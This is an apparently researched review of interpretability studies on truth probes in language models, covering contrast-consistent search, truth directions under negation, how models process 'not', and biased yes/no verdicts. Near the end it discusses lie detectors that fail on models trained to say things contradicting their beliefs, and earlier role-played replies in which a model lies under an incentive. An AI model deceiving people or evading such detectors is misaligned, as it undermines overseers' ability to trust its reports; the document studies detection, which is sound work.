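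A probe with thousands of weights might also find a pattern in almost anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's trained weights with random ones. Four kinds of probe then separated true from false statements about animals with an AUROC of only 0.50–0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes depended on something the model had learned.

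### Why a probe can get negations backwards

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can succeed without detecting truth, because it can rely on any property that correlates with truth in those statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as one such property. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a probe for close association would give a high score to both "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is not in China". It would be wrong about the second sentence because it is insensitive to negation, as a model's verdicts can be.

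How probable the model finds a sentence is a similar property. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it:

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model predicts as most probable is France. A probe that detected only how probable the text is would therefore perform very well on the affirmative statements but rank most of the negated ones in the wrong order.

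Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a classifier Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated ones. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that matched truth in its training data but not beyond it. This left open whether the models lacked a general representation of truth or the classifier had failed to find it.

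Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes might only be detecting probable text. They trained other probes to tell likely endings from unlikely ones in text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on data where true statements tended to be improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements carried over much better, so the models must represent something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

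### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probing method that uses negation from the start and needs no labels. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and creates two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". Exactly one must be true, so CCS searches for a direction that gives them opposite scores.

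Let *p*⁺ be the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ its probability that the "No" version is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so CCS also needs the confidence loss. The table shows both losses for some invented probabilities.

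| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss is twice as large for accepting both versions of a claim as for rejecting both, though the two errors seem equally bad. Later researchers have used a symmetrical loss.

A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would have a total loss of zero, because it would label every "Yes" version true and every "No" version false. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the published accuracies use whichever reading scores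 better on the test set.

On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for their preference for one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models resisted this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the activations still held information that the answers no longer reflected.

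### Other features that pass the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, can fit the CCS losses perfectly. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives *h* to the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* to the "No" version is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, but it answers "Yes" whenever the question mentions an animal and "No" otherwise.

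The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues prompted Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that use no labels, applied to the model's activations, fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two other methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS runs did too, some perfectly, and they differed from the other CCS runs only in their random starting values.

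In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then mostly recovered Alice's opinion. Plots of the activations still showed a weaker separation by the review's actual sentiment, so the model had also represented the right answer, but the methods had found the most prominent feature.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. The consistency loss may also matter less than its role in the method suggests. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that taking the direction along which the paired activations vary most is 97–98% as effective as CCS.

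### Opposite, perpendicular and aligned

Marks and Tegmark instead used short, uncontroversial statements labelled true or false, and made the negated versions by inserting "not". When they plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements formed separate clusters within each dataset. The direction from the false cluster to the true one was often similar across datasets, but not always.

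In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. Directions for pairs such as "larger than" and "smaller than", which contain no negation, were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but aligned in LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models first represent surface properties such as close association, and that later layers and larger models represent more abstract ones, including truth.

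A varied training set helps because close association correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements but negatively in negated ones, so a probe trained on both can't rely on association. Adding the negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on other topics, mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish words.

### A direction for truth and a direction for the proposition

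Bürger and colleagues turned this pattern into an equation. They approximate the activations *a* for a statement by

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ*·t_G + *τ*·*p*·t_P

where *μ* is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones it points the opposite way.

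The name of t_P can mislead, because this direction doesn't record whether a sentence contains "not". Like *t*·*n* in the scoring model for verdicts, the product *τ*·*p* shows whether the proposition holds, and that is what t_P records. (t_G corresponds to the truth-tracking coefficient bT, and t_P to the negation-insensitivity coefficient bTN.)

Bürger and colleagues estimate the two directions by least squares, choosing the vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the solution is simple:

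1. For affirmative statements, take half the difference between the average activations of the true and the false ones. According to the equation, this equals t_G + t_P.
2. Do the same for negated statements, which gives t_G − t_P.
3. Add the two results and halve the sum to get t_G.
4. Subtract the second from the first and halve the result to get t_P.

### A worked example in two dimensions

An invented example shows how one probe can reverse under negation while another doesn't. Suppose t_G has length 1, t_P has length 2, and the two are at right angles. After the averages are subtracted, each of the four sentences about the Sun has a position along t_G and another along t_P.

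| Sentence | Along t_G | Along t_P | Score, probe trained on affirmatives | Score, probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sun is a star" (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| "The Sun is a planet" (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| "The Sun is not a planet" (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| "The Sun is not a star" (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A mass-mean probe trained on the two affirmative sentences gets the direction (1, 2), so its score is the position along t_G plus twice the position along t_P. It classifies both affirmative sentences correctly, with a wide margin, and both negated sentences incorrectly. When the probe is trained on all four sentences, the positions along t_P cancel out, so the direction becomes (1, 0). The probe then classifies all four correctly, though with a smaller margin.

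Any probe direction (*a*, *b*) where *a* is greater than twice the absolute value of *b* also ranks all four sentences correctly. These directions form a cone around t_G, which narrows as t_P gets longer relative to t_G.

The lengths also decide how the affirmative and negated truth directions relate to each other. Their dot product, which is positive if they point broadly the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite ways, is

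(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer, the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and a probe trained on affirmative statements gets the negated ones backwards. If the lengths are equal, the directions are at right angles and the probe can't separate the negated statements. If t_G is longer, the probe works for both. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, which the equation predicts if t_P is longer in early layers and t_G is longer in later ones.

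### How well the general direction carries over

Bürger and colleagues mostly used layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Along t_G, true statements of both polarities separated from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to one for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in five other models of up to 27 billion parameters, including the version of LLaMA3-8B without instruction tuning.

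They then used these findings to build a classifier called TTPD. It learns t_G and a second direction that does separate affirmative from negated statements, then fits a decision rule to a statement's positions along both. It uses the second direction because the best cut-off between true and false differs slightly between the polarities. The table compares the percentage of statements that TTPD and other methods classified correctly. All the methods were trained on equal numbers of short affirmative and negated statements.

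| Method | Topics not in the training data | Role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so the balanced training data probably mattered more than the new method. TTPD did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. It outperformed logistic regression and CCS on statements joined by "and" or "or", and it was only a few points less accurate on German translations than in English. On comparisons between numbers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", its accuracy was 98–99%, compared with 90–92% for logistic regression. These comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, so LLaMA3-8B didn't seem to treat "smaller" as a negated form of "larger".

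The role-played replies came from scenarios such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide a termite problem. LLaMA3-8B wrote the replies, and one of the researchers sorted them into lies and truthful answers, leaving 104 clear cases. A probe might detect the incentive to lie instead of the lie. TTPD correctly classified 82% of the truthful replies given despite an incentive to lie, which is evidence against this, but there were only six such replies.

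Many of TTPD's errors came from its cut-off rather than its direction. It misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false statements that it called true, even though t_G ranked the true and false city statements perfectly. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was perfect but the criterion was wrong. A probe can itself be biased, so a researcher who sees it call too many statements true shouldn't assume that the model has an endorsement bias.

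The two directions account for more than 60% of the variation related to truth after activations are averaged within each topic, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. It failed on other topics, so it must have used features specific to cities. A probe trained on a single topic can learn such features by mistake, so balancing topics in the training data matters for the same reason as balancing polarity.

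### From the proposition to the sentence, layer by layer

The layer 12 results cover only one stage of the model's computation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not show this reversal.

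The strengths of the two directions changed in step with this:

| Layer | Share of truth-related variation along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 and later | shrinking | larger than t_P's |

If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, as in the worked example.

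The early probes separated true from false affirmative statements, which all have the same polarity, so Poulis and colleagues' description of these probes as capturing sentence polarity can't be quite right. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and the country belong together, and the middle layers seem to represent whether the sentence is true given the "not". Clark and Chase proposed a similar order of steps for human readers, though the mechanisms may differ.

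They also argue that the two-dimensional pattern reflects a transitional stage in the model and isn't a universal property of truth directions. This limits Bürger and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute their equation, which can describe every layer if the lengths of the two vectors vary. The roughly equal lengths are specific to layer 12.

### Does the failure belong to the probe or the model?

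Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They used linear probes and a small neural network like the one Levinstein and Herrmann had criticised. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negated statements |
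|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that capable models represent truth consistently across negation and weaker ones don't, and that a better probe therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

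The trend fits Marks and Tegmark's findings on model size, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. An AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than guessing. If t_G and t_P are about equally strong, the equation predicts values around 0.5, so chance would largely determine which topics pass. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at only one layer, which was around layer 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found that probes on the instruction-tuned version of that model go from almost completely backwards to reliable within a few layers, so a model that fails at one layer may succeed at a later one. The probe's training data and layer matter a great deal, while its design seems to matter little.

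Bao and colleagues also used a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, with 20 answers per question. Accuracy rose from 55.3% for all answers to 64.1% for those the probe accepted. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. It could partly distinguish true answers from false ones, but it was strongly biased towards labelling answers true.

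### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Probes also detected truth much less accurately when a statement required more than recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues compared simple statements about cities with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained and tested on the counting statements had an AUROC of about 0.82, and the signal appeared only in later layers. With two cities in the list, probes were nearly perfect, probably because the model could check both cities without counting. Adding a third city caused most of the drop. A probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city version.

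Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes could separate correct from incorrect one-operation sums in later layers, but they did much worse with two or three operations. Problems with more operations also make longer sentences, so length may account for part of the decline. The models may also store the truth of harder statements in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't detect.

Instructions also changed the directions. Earlier studies of truth directions often gave models a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction with this instruction was almost at right angles to the direction for bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, and replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Leaving out "Answer"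 mostly removed the effect. Prompts with an irrelevant opening, such as "Read the following sentence", also changed the direction, but less.

The instruction helped some probes generalize better. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to statements about cities without the instruction, but the average AUROC was 0.96 with it. Having to evaluate a statement may make a model's representations of different kinds of correctness more alike.

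These limits matter when comparing probes with verdicts, because a model always gives its verdict in reply to a question or instruction. A direction found using bare statements may differ from the one present when the model answers. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, and they tested only four models, each with two to nine billion parameters.

### Being able to read truth from a model is not evidence that the model uses it

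A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that separates true from false statements, but the model may base its verdict on other information. To find out what it uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about Spanish words. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict didn't change, and 1 means the model treated the statement as it would normally treat one with the opposite truth value. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-13B.

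| Training data | Probe | False statements made "true" | True statements made "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

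The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet their effects on the verdict were very different. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction affects the verdict. The direction in the last row came from text with no factual claims, and the corresponding probes were poor at detecting truth in general, but the direction still had a large effect on the verdict.

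Every statement in this test was affirmative, and for affirmative statements t_G and t_P both point from false to true. A push along either could therefore make a false statement look true, so the test can't show whether the model's verdict depended on the truth of the sentence or of the underlying proposition, ignoring any negation. Negated statements would separate the two. For example, "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" is false. A push along t_G should move the verdict towards "true", while a push along t_P should, if anything, reinforce the verdict "false", because it strengthens the signal that "uno" does mean "one". Bürger and colleagues list interventions on the two directions as future work.

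Probes may also detect whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark can't rule this out because they used only uncontroversial statements. The difference matters for popular misconceptions, which are widely believed but false.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold a belief that contradicts what they say, and confirmed the beliefs using the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on 31 others that lied because a prompt led them to. On those 31 models, four detectors worked better the more capable the model was. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained strong on the 13 trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.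 Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

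## From internal judgment to stated answer

A probe can sometimes separate true claims from false ones even when the model's own answers don't. In such cases, information in the activations is lost or distorted before it reaches the answer. Two 2026 studies look for where this happens. In one, models complete sentences that contain "not". In the other, models judge a proposed answer, and only the wording of the question about it changes.

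### How "not" can have an effect and still lose

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models of about seven billion parameters on pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They prepared 162 pairs in four phrasings each and chose one correct word to complete each sentence, "frog" and "dog" in this example.

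Their two measures both use the logit difference Δ, which is the raw score of "dog" minus the raw score of "frog":

- Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the correct word scores higher. Δ should be below zero for the affirmative sentence and above zero for the negated one.
- Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which Δ is higher for the negated sentence than for the affirmative one.

A pair can count as sensitive even when the model gets the negated sentence wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that "frog" scores 9 and "dog" scores 4 after the affirmative sentence, and that they score 7 and 6 after the negated one. Δ rises from −5 to −1, so the odds of "dog" against "frog" become about 55 times as high, but "frog" still scores higher.

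The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows accuracy on negated sentences after an intervention in the later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
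| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The sensitivity scores show that "not" nearly always shifts the models' predictions in the right direction, even though their accuracy is near 50%, about what guessing would give. Sensitivity is a lenient measure because any increase in Δ counts, however small. But Zhou and colleagues checked that the average increase was larger than for randomly chosen pairs of words.

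"Dog" is also just one of many correct completions. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several correct and several incorrect words, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy on affirmative sentences.

### Constructing "not gas" and suppressing "gas"

A network could handle "an animal that is not an amphibian" by suppression or construction. In suppression, it raises the scores of all animals and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of something else, such as mammals, and raises the scores of words that fit it.

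Each layer of these networks has two main parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process each token's numbers separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Zhou and colleagues found these steps:

1. Early attention heads copy information about "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier at that position can tell almost perfectly whether the sentence is negated.
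2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry information about the whole negated phrase to the last token. Disabling attention there sharply reduces accuracy on negated sentences.
3. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 raise the scores of words that fit the negated phrase.

To find out what the middle layers carry, Zhou and colleagues converted the attention output directly into word scores. For "not gas", the high-scoring words included "solid", and for "not in Asia" they included "America". Another language model then searched the ten highest-scoring words at each of nine layers and found at least one related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples. It also found words related to the original concept among the lowest-scoring words in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct the meaning of the negated phrase and suppress the original concept, but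 rely more on construction.

The comparison between 80% and 30% probably exaggerates the difference, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "Asia", and the search had 90 chances to find one. Both kinds of word turned up most often at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage, and this overlap is better evidence than the percentages.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, which examined negated facts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, describes the process somewhat differently. "Not" first changes the representation of the relation, such as being the capital of a country. Later layers then attend less to the subject, which moves the prediction away from the original answer. This is closer to suppression, and to Yoon and colleagues' explanation of why commercial models repeat their answers. Models may process the two kinds of sentence differently because "not an amphibian" suggests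 other classes of animal, while "not the capital of Spain" suggests no particular city.

Results for individual attention heads may not carry over to other sentences either. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced how the small version of GPT-2 handles negation to a few heads. Disabling them lowered the model's measured sensitivity to negation on one set of sentences but raised it on another.

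### The late pull towards "frog"

If the middle layers process "not" correctly, something later must favour "frog". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what they call shortcut attention heads, which promote words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence is negated. To test this, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last token could attend only to itself and the marker that starts the text. These two tokens already received 64–80% of the models' attention, so the change was fairly mild.

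In Llama 3.1 8B, restricting attention from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%, so the model still got about a third of them wrong. All six models improved on negated sentences, and their accuracy on affirmative sentences stayed close to normal. These gains are probably a little inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

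The intervention may have helped without improving how the models process "not". "Frog" outscores the alternative by a wide margin after most affirmative sentences, but by a narrow margin, if at all, after many negated ones. Lowering its score by the same amount everywhere would correct many completions of negated sentences and make few completions of affirmative ones wrong. This is consistent with a shortcut that raises the score of "frog" by a fairly constant amount.

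The shortcut seems to arise during pre-training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. All six models were base models, with no later training to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pre-training. Accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. This curve is what we would expect if the model learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learned to use "not" properly. The curve doesn't show when the individual heads formed.

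These experiments test how models complete sentences, so they don't show how the models would judge a finished sentence such as "A frog is not an amphibian".

### When a single threshold spoils the verdict

A model's stated verdicts can also be biased toward one answer, whatever the claim. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a list of premises and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time.

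The model's logits contained more information than its answers. The margin, which is the logit of YES minus that of NO, was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, so the model always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a constant on arguments with other logical structures, and subtracting it from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and moved the average margin close to zero.

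The model's bias was mostly towards the word "yes". When the question was negated, the model still usually answered YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were about invalid conclusions, for which YES had become the right answer. The few NO answers therefore mostly followed the original question.

A probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.964, only 0.076 higher than the margin's. In Qwen3 4B, whose answers were 93.2% correct, the probe's advantage was 0.010. The probe still reached 0.817 when the premises were missing, so some of what it detected had nothing to do with logic. The plausibility of the conclusions must have accounted for part of its result.

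Comparing the answers, the margin and a probe helps locate a failure:

- If the margin ranks the cases well but the answers are poor, the threshold is wrong.
- If a probe works but the margin doesn't, the information is in the activations and the output fails to reflect it.
- If neither works, the activations may contain no usable judgment. Qwen3 0.6B was in this position when it had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, with AUROCs of 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe.

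A large gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's could come from a wrong threshold or a deeper failure, and comparing the two accuracies can't show which. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found such a gap on 80 questions whose prompts contradict common knowledge, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35–53% of the time.

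Ding and Zhang also changed the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. Moving them along a single direction hardly affected the answers. In another test, they replaced the whole state at layer 27, near the end of the network, with the state from a matching question that agreed with common knowledge. This corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But the transplanted state may have carried over the answer to the matching question, so the result doesn't show that the model could have used the information already in the original state.

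### Asking whether the same answer is correct or incorrect

A threshold can't explain every failure. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in mathematics, trivia and other subjects, then judge their own answers. The prompt gave the question and the proposed answer, then asked, "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." Other versions asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, or reversed the labels so that "No", "False" or "0" meant correct.

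Jang and colleagues distinguish a model's judgment (its internal assessment) from its verdict (the response it gives). They measure the judgment with a "readout", essentially a mass-mean probe on the final-layer activations just before the verdict. They fit its direction, *w*, on the plain question and apply it unchanged to the other questions.

If *w* partly reflects which word the model is about to say, it will fail when that word changes its meaning. The method tries to remove this part in four steps:

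1. For each proposed answer, record the activations under two instructions and subtract one set from the other. Everything except the instruction is the same, so the difference shows the instruction's effect.
2. Subtract the average difference for that pair of instructions. This leaves the way the effect varies from one proposed answer to another.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Keep only directions that recur when the data are split in half, typically about eight. They span the expression subspace and form the columns of a matrix *E*.
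4. Remove the part of *w* that lies in this subspace by calculating (*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The score along the new direction is the isolated judgment.

Finding the subspace requires no information about which answers are correct, although fitting *w* does.

An invented two-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose the first coordinate records whether the proposed answer is correct, and the second whether the model is about to say "Yes" or "No".

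| Question and proposed answer | Activations | Score with *w* = (1, 3) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct?", right answer | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| "Correct?", wrong answer | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| "Incorrect?", right answer | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| "Incorrect?", wrong answer | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The original readout is correct for the plain question but reverses the answer for the negated one. The differences between the two questions are (0, 6) for the right answer and (0, −6) for the wrong one, so SVD finds the direction (0, 1). Removing it from *w* leaves (1, 0), which is correct for both questions. The arithmetic is the same as for t_G and t_P, but here the coordinate that causes the error represents the upcoming word, not the underlying proposition.

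In the real models, about half of the squared length of *w* lay in the expression subspace. The table gives the average AUROC over 14 combinations of four models and four test sets. The last column shows a readout fitted separately for each instruction, using labels.

| Instruction | Original readout | Verdict | Isolated judgment | Readout fitted to this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct?", yes or no | 0.815 | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
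| "Incorrect?", yes or no | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Labels reversed, "No" for correct | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Labels reversed, "False" for correct | 0.665 | 0.593 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Labels reversed, "0" for correct | 0.787 | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.810 |

The verdict's AUROC fell from 0.788 to 0.665, which means the models' logits became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A shifted threshold, the failure in Qwen3 0.6B, can't explain this drop because it doesn't change an AUROC.

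The method also worked for judging whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a reply is safe. With the negated question, the original readout became useless, falling to 0.504 for entailment and 0.480 for safety, while the isolated judgment reached 0.827 and 0.891. The verdicts scored 0.627 and 0.782, compared with 0.864 and 0.894 for the plain questions.

Several controls suggest that the effect is specific to this subspace. Removing random directions changed nothing, and removing the directions along which activations vary most made the readout worse. Removing information about which instruction the model had received left the median AUROC for the negated question at about 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the isolated judgment. The subspace also worked with new wordings of the instructions.

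However, Jang and colleagues left only the negated questions about correctness out of the data for the subspace, and included negated questions about entailment and safety. Without the latter, the isolated judgment reached only 0.733. The method needs examples of negation, though they can come from another task.

### A readout can fail because the model succeeds

The verdict and the original readout have similar averages under the negated question, at 0.665 and 0.650, but they often fail in different models. The table shows the AUROC for three of the 14 combinations.

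| Model and test set | Verdict, "correct?" | Verdict, "incorrect?" | Original readout, "incorrect?" | Isolated judgment, "incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, TriviaQA | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.757 | 0.351 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.944 | 0.965 |

Qwen2.5 14B handled the negated question almost as well as the plain one. It tended to answer "No" for correct answers, so a readout that partly detected when the model was about to say "Yes" ranked most cases backwards. Qwen2.5 7B tended to answer as though the question were still "Is it correct?". Its verdicts were therefore worse than chance, but the readout still worked because "Yes" still tended to go with correct answers. On the MMLU questions, this model's verdict on the negated question contradicted its verdict on the plain one in 71% of cases.

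The relationship is loose, since Llama 3.1 8B's verdict and readout both stayed good on mathematics. But a probe's failure under a new instruction is clearly not enough to show that the model no longer distinguishes true claims from false ones.

The disagreement between instructions appears late in the network. Halfway through, the original readout had an AUROC of 0.78–0.79 whether the question was plain, negated or used "No" to mean correct. Nine tenths of the way through, its AUROC was 0.81 for the plain question and 0.63–0.65 for the other two. Reading the middle layer would therefore recover most of what the isolated judgment recovers at the end.

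Research on multiple-choice questions points to a similar order. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that a probe could identify which option a model would choose as soon as the model had processed the last one. Information about which letter to produce appeared later, closer to the answer. Models therefore seem to choose the content first and then match it to a symbol. That matching can fail badly. When Villuri and colleagues used "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the margin in Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it almost always ranked invalid items above valid ones.

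### Does only the expression fail?

Jang and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the same judgment while its verdict changes. Their results support a weaker claim, that information about correctness stays readable. They fitted the main readout using the test sets' labels, and the model's verdict may not depend on what the readout finds.

They addressed part of this problem by fitting another readout to the models' own verdicts on the plain question. They isolated it in the same way and applied it to the activations under the negated question. Its median AUROC was 0.925 for predicting the plain verdict and 0.675 for predicting the judgment implied by the negated verdict. Where the two verdicts contradicted each other, its AUROC for the plain verdict was 0.953. The activations under the negated question therefore still contain information about how the model would answer the plain question.

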